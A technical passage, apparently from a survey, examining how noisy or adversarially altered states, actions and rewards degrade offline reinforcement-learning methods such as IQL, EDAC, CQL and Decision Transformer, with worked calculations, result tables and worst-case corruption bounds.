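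On Hopper and Walker2d, noisy next states gave the targets a much higher kurtosis than clean data did, while noisy rewards changed the distribution little. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns. This correlation comes from only a few datasets, but Yang and colleagues also tested the link by replacing the squared loss with one that gives extreme targets less influence, which made IQL much more robust to next-state noise. That change became part of their method, Robust IQL (RIQL).

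Moving a next state by at most one standard deviation changes the targets more than replacing a reward with any number up to 30, because the reward noise has a fixed limit that is modest for these tasks. A skilled Hopper policy earns roughly 3 per step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a good state is worth about 300, and a reward error of 30 changes its target by about 10%.

A corrupted next state can shift the target by any amount, because the target includes the value network's output at that state. In clean data, nearly every next state also appears in the state column, so training keeps its value reasonable. The standard noise alters the next state but not the state column, so the network may have to evaluate a combination of joint angles and speeds that no record contains and no robot could reach. IQL doesn't prevent this, because it only avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

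This explanation implies that the problem should be milder when the dataset stores whole trajectories. A wrong reading then appears as the next state in one transition and as the current state in the following one, so training at least constrains its value, though it fits that value to a misleading outcome.

### A minimum that keeps falling

IQL uses the lower of two Q-estimates, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. To test whether this helps, Yang and colleagues trained a version with a single Q-network. It did worse than standard IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better with noisy next states. On Hopper with noisy next states, standard IQL's value estimates fell throughout training and became hugely negative.

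A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If two independent estimates are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is

$$m - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx m - 0.56\,\sigma.$$

The reduced value enters the target for the preceding state, where the minimum reduces it again. If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, the total underestimate $B$ settles where

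$$B = 0.56\,\sigma + \gamma B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{0.56\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the underestimate is $56\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures the disagreement between the networks. On clean data, their estimates for recorded actions are nearly the same, so $\sigma$ is small and the underestimate does little harm. Heavy-tailed targets increase $\sigma$ because each network responds differently to the rare extremes.

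So far the underestimate is large but finite. It can grow without limit if the disagreement grows as the estimates fall. Suppose the disagreement is proportional to the accumulated error, so that $\sigma = kB$. Each round of updates then multiplies $B$ by $\gamma + 0.56k$, which is greater than 1 once $k$ exceeds about 0.018. A disagreement of 2% of the accumulated error would therefore be enough to make the values fall indefinitely. The calculation leaves out the upward pull of IQL's expectile, so the real threshold is probably higher.

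The same minimum helps with the other kinds of corruption. The networks' estimates tend to vary more on corrupted records, so those records get lower estimates and count for less when IQL copies actions. With IQL's usual setting of $\beta = 3$, lowering a record's advantage by 0.5 divides its weight by about 4.5.

### Pessimism about recorded actions

EDAC and MSG treat disagreement between networks as a sign that the data do not support an action, but corrupted records cause disagreement even about actions in the data. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between an ensemble's mean and one of its lower quantiles was larger on corrupted records than on clean ones.

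Pessimism relies on value estimates being less uncertain for recorded actions than for unrecorded ones. For example, a recorded action might have a mean estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unrecorded action a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting 1.54 standard deviations, which gives the expected minimum of ten independent, normally distributed estimates, leaves the recorded action ahead at 9.2 to 3.4. If corruption raises the recorded action's standard deviation to 5, its penalized estimate drops to 2.3, and the policy switches to the unrecorded action.

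The problem with the minimum is also worse in EDAC, because its TD target uses the minimum over the whole ensemble. By the same calculation as before, ten networks with a constant disagreement would produce an underestimate of about $154\sigma$ instead of $56\sigma$. The shared minimum cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MSG gives each network its own target and still averaged only 7.2 with noisy next states.

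EDAC and MSG both use a policy that searches for the action with the highest estimated value. Yang and colleagues tested how much this step matters by changing parts of IQL, using Hopper and Walker2d data with 10% corruption in each of the four elements. Setting the expectile to an ordinary mean, or removing it, lowered the score. When they kept the expectile but trained the policy to maximise $Q$ directly, the score fell almost to zero, far below behaviour cloning. The value functions still learned only from recorded actions, so the failure came from letting the policy choose actions whose values were overestimated.

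IQL trains its policy only by reweighting recorded actions. If corruption makes an action's estimated value too high, the policy gives that action too much weight, which is usually a smaller error than choosing an action that isn't in the dataset.

On Walker2d, the performance of the ensemble methods EDAC and MSG dropped sharply even when only 10% of states, rewards or next states were noisy.

### Policies tied to wrong actions

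Staying close to recorded actions is safe only if the records show what the robot did. A simple policy constraint, from a method called TD3+BC, trains the policy to minimise

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on the value estimates. If $Q$ rises at a constant rate $g$ near the recorded actions, the best policy output is $\bar a + \lambda g/2$, where $\bar a$ is the mean recorded action in that state. Random noise barely changes $\bar a$, because it averages out. If an attacker moves 30% of the actions by $\delta$ in the same harmful direction, $\bar a$ moves by $0.3\,\delta$, and the constraint holds the policy near the wrong place.

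The scores fit this account. Averaged over the three tasks, behaviour cloning scored 25.7 with random action noise and 11.6 with adversarial changes, while IQL fell from 63.3 to 31.0. But EDAC, which does not copy recorded actions, also fell from 77.1 to 33.4. One reason is that a wrong action also causes the critic to credit the outcome to an action that did not cause it. Another is that Yang and colleagues used an EDAC agent's value function to choose the changes. When they doubled the scale of the adversarial changes, no method scored above 9.2 on Walker2d, and RIQL scored 7.9.

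An attack designed against one learner does not necessarily hurt another. CQL, for example, averaged 48.3 with adversarial state changes but only 23.7 with random state noise. However, every method's overall average was lower under adversarial than under random corruption.

Random actions do not mislead the critic if the robot really carried them out, which matters when interpreting the random-action experiment in *Drift Q-Learning* (June 2026). Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues propose DriftQL, whose policy generates several candidate actions for each state. Training pulls each candidate towards the recorded action, pushes the candidates apart so that they do not all become the same, and moves them towards higher values. They tested DriftQL with 20%, 30% and 40% random actions on moving a cube with a robot arm and walking a four-legged robot through a large maze.

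DriftQL had the highest success rate on the cube task at every level of randomness. In the maze, ReBRAC, a competing method, did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL did better at 40% randomness. The two methods had similar success rates on the original data. DriftQL reached 93% on the cube task and 95% in the maze, while ReBRAC reached 92% and 91%.

Houssaini and colleagues say they modified the official data-collection rule, but they do not state outright that the simulator carried out the random actions. The tasks come from OGBench, a public benchmark whose developers make datasets by running policies in a simulator and publish the scripts. The natural way to change such a rule is to alter the action before the simulator takes the step. If Houssaini and colleagues did this, the TD targets are correct, and the experiment tests whether a policy constraint copes with poor actions, not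 the effects of heavy-tailed targets or a falling minimum. If they instead replaced the actions after recording them, the test would be closer to standard action corruption, with much larger errors.

### Why wrong rewards sometimes do little harm

Rewards are the only part of a record that a learner can sometimes do without. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Some methods still learned good policies, a few of which beat those trained on the true rewards.

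Their explanation has two parts. The first is that pessimism makes leaving the data costly whatever the rewards are. Let $\tilde r$ be the recorded reward and $\mu$ the distribution of the data, and let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 for a state and action that the data never contain and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le 0.$$

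The constraint requires the policy to stay within the data for the whole episode. "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" calls this tendency a survival instinct. Copying recorded actions one at a time isn't enough to meet the constraint, since a recorded action can lead to a state with no recorded actions.

The second part is a helpful bias in the data. If every policy that stays within the data earns a high true reward, the constraint is enough to produce a good policy, and the recorded rewards hardly matter. The extreme case is data from an optimal policy, since only optimal behavior stays within them. A more common case is a dataset whose longer trajectories are better ones, for instance because the experimenter stops an episode when the robot falls.

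Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Trajectories that touched the lava ended early, while those that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method that subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$, reached the key with all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning failed because it also copied the steps that led to the lava.

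The theorem combines the two parts. It assumes that the data cover everything the optimal policy would do, that the method is pessimistic enough, and that the data have the helpful bias for the whole class of wrong rewards considered. Under these assumptions, the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. The method therefore needs either correct rewards or favourably biased data.

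Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to test when offline RL can learn good policies from wrong rewards. On the Hopper medium data, where a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length, ATAC and PSPI, two methods with provable pessimism, generally learned good policies from wrong rewards. IQL sometimes did. CQL failed almost completely on the Walker2d datasets. On the expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five methods reached expert level regardless of the rewards. ATAC and PSPI also matched or beat behaviour cloning on most of 15 robot-arm tasks, where trajectories that reached the goal were treated as having unlimited length.

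The effect was much weaker on medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where wrong rewards generally gave worse policies than true ones. Those datasets contain many kinds of behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data in many ways, most of them poor. A more varied dataset can therefore make a method more dependent on correct rewards. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than behaviour cloning in most cases.

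Yang and colleagues used these datasets, so the survival instinct probably explains little of IQL's score of 59.1 with noisy rewards. A simpler explanation is that 70% of the rewards were still correct and the noise in the rest averaged zero. EDAC's results also suggest that the variance of reward errors does more harm than their direction. EDAC averaged 15.2 when 30% of the rewards were random numbers between −30 and 30, but 39.6 when 30% had their signs reversed.

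Noise obscures sparse rewards much more easily than dense ones. Yang and colleagues ran IQL on four maze tasks in which the robot earns a reward only at the goal, corrupting 20% of the records. IQL's average score was 49.0 with noisy actions and 5.6 with noisy rewards.

When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the transitions that end an episode from the Hopper and Walker2d data. Without those records, a fall leads to states outside the data, which pessimism penalises. With them, a fall would end the episode and stop the losses from negated rewards, making falling attractive. The protection against wrong rewards therefore probably depends on having correct records of when episodes ended, which limits how easily others can use the result.

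Li and colleagues' result also depends on correct next states, because they change only the rewards and their proof assumes the recorded transitions are genuine. In a grid world with lava, if one record wrongly showed a step from the near side of the lava to the far side, a policy could appear to stay within the data while walking into the lava.

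## Why small datasets make the damage worse

The same corruption rate does more harm in a small dataset because the learner has fewer correct records to offset the errors. The standard reward noise shrinks the expected average reward to 70% of its true value whether the log holds 3,000 transitions or three million, yet policies trained on the smaller log do much worse. Part of that gap would exist without the noise, since policies trained on little data do badly anyway.

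### What changes when the bias does not

The most obvious difference is that average rewards vary more in small datasets. Suppose a good action always earns 3 and a poor one always earns 1. Under the standard reward noise, their recorded rewards average 2.1 and 0.7 in expectation, so the good action should still look better by 1.4. With 31 records of an action, the standard deviation of its average reward is about 1.7. With three records, it is about 5.5, roughly four times the gap between the actions, which makes the gap very hard to detect.

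Q-learning then turns this variance into bias by taking a maximum. If two actions are equally good, the larger of their estimates exceeds their common mean by roughly 0.56 standard deviations on average, which is about 1.0 with 31 records and 3.1 with three. Having fewer records therefore makes the TD target more biased, even though it doesn't add bias to the averages themselves.

Pessimism can also work poorly when counts are small. A penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 3.2 times as large for an action with three records as for one with 31. Once the penalty outweighs the differences in value between actions, the policy picks the action with the most records instead of the best one. *Less is More* (2026) cites earlier work in which pessimism became too conservative on small or poorly covered datasets and caused large drops in performance.

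A small dataset also has fewer correct records near each state. The HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset has 202 trajectories, and Xu and colleagues cut it to 20 in their main experiments. With 30% of the states corrupted, about half the transitions are intact, which leaves roughly 9,800 in the reduced dataset and 99,000 in the full one. A small dataset can also miss whole behaviours, and correcting its errors would not restore them. If ten of the 202 trajectories showed very good running, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

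Neural networks can also memorise bad records. Xu and colleagues trained DT for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, each 20 time steps long. Training therefore used each record in the full HalfCheetah dataset about 630 times and each one in the reduced dataset about 6,400 times. With so many repetitions, a network can learn individual wrong actions as well as the general pattern. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a network trained to detect corrupted records. With the ordinary training loss, the network detected some of them at first but soon overfitted to the corrupted data.

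*Sparse-Reg* (2025) reports that offline methods in general overfit small datasets, even uncorrupted ones. It cites earlier work in which performance began to fall after a certain number of training steps. The problem was severe below 100,000 samples.

### When most of the nearby records are wrong

Many defences against corruption trust whatever most of the data agree on. This works for a large dataset as a whole if 30% of its records are wrong, but a learner estimates the value of a state mainly from the records near it, and there may be few of those. If errors are independent and $n$ is odd, the probability that most of the $n$ nearby records are corrupt is

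$$P(n) = \sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{\,n-k}.$$

If each record independently has a 30% chance of being corrupt, the probability that corrupt records are the majority in a group of three is $3\times0.3^2\times0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$. The probability falls to 7.8% for 11 records and just under 1% for 31. If a dataset has 1,000 separate regions with three records each, corrupt records will be the majority in about 216 of them. With 31 records per region, roughly ten times as much data, that number drops to about ten.

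A policy passes through many regions in one episode. If it visits 20 of them, and errors in different regions are independent, the chance that it avoids every region where most records are corrupt is under 1% with three records per region and 83% with 31. One such region doesn't always ruin an episode, but it can end one, for example by causing a walking robot to fall.

In a region where most records are corrupt, a defence that discounts outliers may discount the correct record. How often this happens depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. If two of three records are wrong in opposite directions, the correct one is still the median. Two random errors fall on the same side about half the time, so the median of three is wrong with a probability of about 12%, lower than the 21.6% probability of a corrupt majority. Reversing the sign of positive rewards always lowers them, so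 the full 21.6% applies.

Extra data stops helping once more than half of the transitions are corrupted. Corrupting 30% of states in the trajectory format puts an error in 51% of transitions, so corrupted transitions slightly outnumber intact ones even in a very large dataset. A method that learns from separate transitions then has to rely on the errors being inconsistent with each other.

### Experiments on reduced datasets

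Xu and colleagues ran the main comparison of methods on small corrupted datasets. They kept 10% of the trajectories in the MuJoCo medium-replay data, 1% of those in the Adroit expert data, and all of the Kitchen data. This left 20,000 to 33,000 transitions per MuJoCo task and 10,000 per Adroit task. They then corrupted the states, actions or rewards at the usual rate of 30% and scale of 1, and trained each method with four seeds.

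The table gives average scores under random corruption. UWMSG is a version of MSG that gives uncertain records less weight.

| Method | MuJoCo (10%) | Kitchen (full) | Adroit (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 31.1 |
| CQL | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| UWMSG | 10.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| RIQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| DT | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 45.1 |

Decision Transformer had no special protection against corruption, but it still beat RIQL and UWMSG, two methods designed for corrupted data. Xu and colleagues, whose robust version of Decision Transformer did better still, conclude that temporal-difference methods are weak when data are limited. They point out that RIQL and UWMSG even scored below behaviour cloning.

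Results differed widely between task groups. RIQL beat behaviour cloning on MuJoCo and Kitchen, and its average score was lower only because of Adroit. Adroit also accounts for nearly 90% of the gap between RIQL and DT. RIQL scored slightly higher than DT on Kitchen.

Kitchen is also a poor test of the effect of small datasets. Only its "complete" dataset is small, with 19 trajectories, while the other two have 136,950 transitions each. UWMSG scored zero on all three, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the only reason it failed.

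For MuJoCo, Xu and colleagues ran the same methods on the full datasets as well:

| Method | 100% of data | 10% of data | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 | 34% |
| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 | 25% |
| UWMSG | 35.6 | 10.6 | 30% |
| RIQL | 47.0 | 13.7 | 29% |
| DT | 48.9 | 21.2 | 43% |

DT kept more of its score than any other method here, but it still lost over half. Behaviour cloning, which uses no TD learning, lost almost as large a share of its score as RIQL did. On the full data, RIQL scored higher than DT with noisy actions (57.8 to 52.4) and noisy rewards (60.4 to 52.3), and far lower only with noisy states (22.7 to 42.1).

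RIQL's scores on the full data are probably too low. Xu and colleagues noticed that the scores were lower than those in the original RIQL paper, and suggest that one million training steps were too few for a dataset of that size. With longer training, RIQL might have overtaken DT on the full data. Its drop in score when the data was cut to 10% would then be larger than the table shows.

### Separating scarcity from corruption

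Both columns of that table come from corrupted data, so they do not show how much of the fall is due to corruption. Behaviour cloning offers a way to find out. It ignores rewards, so its scores with noisy rewards are in effect clean scores, and Xu and colleagues report them at both sizes:

| Behaviour cloning on MuJoCo | Clean | Noisy states | Noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of data | 28.7 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
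| 10% of data | 10.6 | 8.6 | 8.1 |

Using less data lowered the score by 18 points even without corruption, while corruption lowered it by two to four points at either dataset size. Corruption therefore removed a larger share of the clean score with the smaller dataset (19–24%, compared with 9–13%), but not more points. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and scores near zero have little room to fall. On HalfCheetah, behaviour cloning dropped from 35.9 to 2.4 with the smaller dataset, without any corruption that could affect it.

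The Kitchen tasks give better evidence that corruption itself does more harm when the dataset is small. On the tiny "complete" dataset, noisy actions lowered behaviour cloning's score by 90%, from 36.0 to 3.5. On the two larger datasets, the same noise lowered it by only 10% and 12%. Noisy states, however, lowered it by 50% to 56% on all three datasets.

This pattern fits the fact that random errors in the labels, here the recorded actions, average out over enough examples, while errors in the input states do not. The three datasets also differ in what the demonstrators did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. But relative to their scores under noisy rewards, DT and RIQL also lost far more to noisy actions on the "complete" dataset than on the others.

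For TD methods, a rough substitute for a clean score is the score after someone has repaired the data. Liu and colleagues trained a generative model to find and correct corrupted records, then trained standard methods on the result. These are average MuJoCo scores with random state noise:

| Method | 100%, corrupted | 100%, repaired | 10%, corrupted | 10%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 37.1 | 49.6 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
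| IQL | 28.1 | 43.0 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| RIQL | 22.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| DT | 42.1 | 58.0 | 20.1 | 32.6 |

On 10% of the data, repair raised CQL's score by less than three points, to 7.1. The same repair on the full data brought it to 49.6, so most of CQL's low score on the small datasets seems to come from having too little data. DT gained much more from repair at the small size, 12.5 points, so corruption accounted for more of its low score.

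Repaired data still contain some errors, though. The repair model learns from the same small dataset, so it probably leaves more errors with 10% of the data than with 100%. If so, the table overstates the effect of scarcity. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting the corrupted records, but the methods' performance did not fully recover, particularly on the small datasets.

### Whether TD learning is to blame

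TD methods usually do poorly on small datasets, but a general fault in TD learning would not explain the exceptions. On the reduced HalfCheetah dataset, which has only 20 trajectories, CQL beat DT with all three kinds of noise, scoring 30.4 to DT's 9.3 when the rewards were noisy. On the reduced Hopper dataset, which is larger, CQL never scored above 2.2, so dataset size cannot explain the difference.

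Xu and colleagues also tested 2% samples of the MuJoCo "medium" and "expert" data, about 20,000 transitions each. On the medium data, RIQL and DT had similar average scores (35.1 and 34.8). On the expert data, DT scored higher, 32.3 to 27.6.

The medium samples are about as small as the reduced medium-replay datasets, where DT had a clear lead. Twenty thousand records from the single policy behind a medium dataset probably cover its usual states fairly densely, while the same number spread over the many policies in medium-replay leaves fewer records near each state. The effect of a dataset's size therefore seems to depend on how varied the behaviour in it is.

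Xu and colleagues also tested two other datasets, using about 20,000 transitions from each. In raw reward, RIQL did slightly better than DT on simulated financial trading (372 to 362), but DT did much better at managing a city's electricity storage (about 37,000 to 29,700).

Imitation suits Adroit, where RIQL did so badly, because the expert datasets contain almost nothing but good behaviour. Weighting actions by estimated advantage therefore has little to add, and if the estimates are noisy, it effectively discards good examples at random. With noisy rewards, behaviour cloning scored 69.7 on these tasks and RIQL scored 39.1.

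Expert data cannot be the only reason for the gap on Adroit, because RIQL was much closer to DT on the MuJoCo expert samples. Corruption doesn't seem to explain the gap either. After Liu and colleagues repaired state noise in the Adroit data, RIQL rose to 64.6, but DT reached 95.4 and CQL stayed at about zero.

Behaviour cloning also loses its advantage when the action labels are wrong in a consistent direction. With adversarial changes to the actions, its score on Adroit fell to 8.4, while RIQL scored 42.4 and DT 47.4. Across all the reduced-data tests with adversarial corruption, RIQL beat behaviour cloning by 30.1 to 25.5.

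Tuning may have helped DT as well. Xu and colleagues chose its sequence length and number of transformer blocks after testing how these settings affected its robustness. They describe no similar search for the TD baselines, although they say that earlier methods needed extensive tuning. However, they trained the baselines for ten times as many steps as DT, and found this sufficient for RIQL to converge on the small datasets. Training the baselines for longer would not necessarily have helped, given the overfitting that *Sparse-Reg* describes. *Sparse-Reg* improved results on small datasets by using sparsity as regularisation, which suggests that at least some of the weakness can be fixed without abandoning TD learning.

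DT differs from the TD baselines in its network as well as its training target. Its transformer takes the last 20 steps as input, whereas a policy given only the current state cannot detect that a reading is inconsistent with earlier ones. To separate the two factors, Xu and colleagues gave RIQL and UWMSG the same transformer as their policy network and left their value networks unchanged. RIQL improved considerably, especially on Adroit, but UWMSG did not.

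RIQL's gain means that its original policy network caused part of its poor performance. The outcomes probably differ because RIQL's policy copies recorded actions and so benefits directly from a network that copies better from noisy inputs, whereas UWMSG's policy follows value estimates that a better policy network cannot correct. Xu and colleagues also attribute UWMSG's result to the difficulty of learning Q-values.

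However, using a transformer does not guarantee good performance. DeFog, a Decision Transformer variant designed for missing frames, averaged 18.8 on Kitchen, below behaviour cloning's 25.3.

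## What can be guaranteed when part of the data is corrupt

Experiments with simulated noise cannot rule out that some other pattern of errors would do far more harm. Theorists have addressed this problem with worst-case bounds and certificates. A worst-case bound caps the return a method can lose on any problem in a given class, whatever form the corruption takes, as long as its total amount is limited. These bounds usually leave constants unspecified, so they show how the loss grows but seldom give a usable number. A certificate is a concrete number for one dataset and one trained policy. For example, it might guarantee that altering any 12 trajectories could not have changed the policy's action in a particular state.

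### Two ways to count corruption

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a model called $\epsilon$-contamination, in which an adversary inspects all $N$ clean transitions and replaces any $\epsilon N$ of them with anything. The share of altered records, $\epsilon$, is called $c$ in the simulated-noise protocol. This adversary is much stronger than the one in that protocol, who alters randomly selected records by a limited amount.

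Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, instead add up the sizes of the errors. Let $(\mathcal{T}^h g)(s,a)$ be the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of the next state, where $g$ is some estimate of state values. Let $\mathcal{T}_i^h$ be the same quantity under the corruption of trajectory $i$. The cumulative corruption level $\zeta$ is a limit on the total difference over $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps:

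$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\zeta_i^h\right| \le \zeta, \qquad \zeta_i^h = \left(\mathcal{T}^h g - \mathcal{T}_i^h g\right)(s_i^h,a_i^h).$$

Each term in the sum is how much the corruption changes an expected TD target. The adversary alters rewards and next states during data collection, but the states and actions are recorded correctly. Yang and colleagues prove a related bound for IQL.

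Two datasets can have the same $\zeta$ but very different $\epsilon$. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records. If 1% of their targets are wrong by 1, then $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 100$. If a slightly biased sensor makes every target wrong by 0.01, $\zeta$ is still 100, but $\epsilon$ is 1. Because $\epsilon = 1$ also allows an adversary to replace the whole dataset, no method can guarantee anything based on $\epsilon$ alone. Bounds in terms of $\zeta$ are therefore better suited to many small errors.

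### Why the loss grows with the number of dimensions

Zhang and colleagues work with linear Markov decision processes. Each state and action has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a] = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

The learner does not know $\theta$ or $\mu$. In the simplest case, the tabular one, each state-action pair has its own feature, so $d$ is the number of pairs.

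Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a loss of order $dH\epsilon$, even if the adversary alters only rewards. To illustrate their argument, suppose 10,000 records are divided equally among ten state-action pairs, so that each pair has 1,000. An adversary who can alter 1% of the records can make all 100 alterations to one pair, corrupting 10% of its records. If rewards are 0 or 1, this can move the pair's average reward by 0.1.

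Suppose the log now shows an average of 0.55 for this action and 0.50 for a rival. The action is better by 0.05 if the data is clean, but worse by 0.05 if the adversary raised its average from 0.45. The log is the same in both cases, so whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 in one of them. If the same choice arises at each of $H$ steps, the loss is $0.05H$, or $dH\epsilon/2$.

Collecting the data differently does not help, because some state-action pair always has at most $1/d$ of the records. Once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$, the adversary can replace every record of that pair. In ordinary robust statistics, by contrast, many estimation errors do not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to solve many separate estimation problems from one mixed dataset, which lets the adversary concentrate on any one of them. An adversary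 can deliberately corrupt most of the records in a small region, which random errors would do only by chance.

### Robust value iteration and coverage

To show that a learner can come close to this limit, Zhang and colleagues modify least-squares value iteration. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected TD target is always a linear function of the features, so a learner can estimate it by linear regression. Their robust version divides the data at random into $H$ parts, one per step, and works backwards from the last step:

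1. Compute the target $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ for each record in the part for step $h$.
2. Fit the targets to the features with a regression method that tolerates a share $\epsilon$ of arbitrary records.
3. Subtract a pessimism penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ if the data do not cover everything, and clip the result to the possible range of returns.
4. Choose the action with the highest estimate in each state, and use that estimate as $\hat V_h$.

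Zhang and colleagues assume that a suitable regression method exists, and they cite work on robust statistics that supplies one.

The guarantee depends on coverage. In the easier case, the data cover every direction in feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data distribution is at least some $\xi > 0$. In a table, this means that every pair makes up at least a share $\xi$ of the data. No penalty is needed, and the loss has one term that vanishes as the dataset grows and another that does not:

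$$\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. One factor of $H$ comes from the size of the targets, another from errors that accumulate over the steps, and a third from splitting the data. Since $\xi$ can be at most $1/d$, the best case is of order $H^3 d\epsilon$, which matches the lower bound in $d$ and $\epsilon$ but exceeds it by a factor of $H^2$.

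Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$. With that factor, the bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about $1/(dH^2)$. For an episode of 1,000 steps with ten features, this is one corrupt record in ten million, ignoring constants. The theorem cannot explain why any method copes with 30% corruption on MuJoCo, both because that level is far above the limit and because MuJoCo tasks are not linear.

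In the harder case, the data cover only what some good policy would do. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage with the relative condition number $\kappa$. In the tabular case, $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. With a suitable penalty, the loss relative to that policy includes a term that more data does not remove. This term is proportional to $\sqrt{d\kappa\epsilon}$, times factors of $H$ and, in one part of it, another $\sqrt{d}$. The square root makes small amounts of corruption much more harmful, since cutting $\epsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% reduces this term only tenfold.

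The part of the penalty that accounts for corruption is roughly

$$H\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that includes $\epsilon$. In a table, this comes to about $H\sqrt{\epsilon/(\nu+\epsilon)}$ for a pair with a share $\nu$ of the data. At 1% corruption, a pair with a quarter of the data gets a penalty of about $0.2H$. A pair with 0.1% of the data gets about $0.95H$, which removes nearly all of the value it could have. This is reasonable, since the adversary could have written every one of its records.

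An older penalty from online reinforcement learning, which equals $H\epsilon/\nu$ in the tabular case, is tighter for the common pair, at $0.04H$, but reaches $10H$ for the rare one. In a simulation with a million records and 1% contamination, Zhang and colleagues found that the older penalty grew rapidly as coverage of one direction worsened, while their own stayed bounded. They conclude that neither penalty is tight and that removing the square root probably requires a new penalty.

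Other guarantees also rely on this algorithm, including one for preference data in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024).

### Not knowing how much is corrupt

The penalty contains $\epsilon$, so computing it requires the corruption rate or a close upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that every method needs this information when the data lacks full coverage. Their example has two actions and a single step. Suppose a log of 10,000 records contains 100 records of action A, all with reward 1, and 9,900 of action B, with an average reward of 0.5.

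Suppose that in a log of 10,000 records, action A pays 1 in all 100 of its records, while action B is known to pay 0.5 on average. The log may be clean, in which case A always pays, or an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the records may have changed all 100 of A's, in which case A never pays. A method whose loss vanishes on every clean dataset must choose A, and loses 0.5 if the log is corrupt. A learner that assumes 1% corruption would choose B instead, and lose 0.5 if the log is clean.

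An online learner could try A a few times and find out. When the data cover every direction, the value iteration above works without a penalty and does not need to know $\epsilon$, if the regression method does not need it either. The difficulty arises when the data are corrupt and some actions are rare in them. Most offline datasets have such actions, and their owners rarely know the corruption rate.

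### Weighting records by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues extend the theory from linear models to general function classes, which could include neural networks, and limit the influence of unusual records by giving them less weight. In ordinary regression, a total corruption of $\zeta$ can move the fitted function by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\zeta}$, measured over the whole dataset. Ye and colleagues therefore divide each record's squared error by a number $\sigma_i^2$, which is

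$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{j}(f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

$z_i$ is the state and action in record $i$, $f$ and $f'$ range over the candidate value functions, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The fraction is large when two functions can nearly agree on the rest of the data and still differ at $z_i$. In a linear model it is at most $\sqrt{\phi(z_i)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(z_i)}$, where $\Lambda$ is now the weighted sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records. The inverse square of this bound is the effective number of records in the direction of $\phi(z_i)$.

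Each weight depends on all the others, so Ye and colleagues compute them iteratively, starting with every $\sigma_i^2$ at 1 and stopping when no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles in a round. They prove that the procedure ends with weights close enough to the ideal ones for the guarantee to hold.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a value of 0.1 in 100 records and a value of 1 in one other record. That single record carries half of the information about the slope, because $1^2 = 100\times 0.1^2$, so an error of 1 in its target moves the fitted slope by 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ close to zero, the first round of weighting sets $\sigma_i^2$ for that record to 7.1 and the second sets it to 9.4, while the other records stay at 1. With the weights from the second round, the same error moves the slope by about 0.10.

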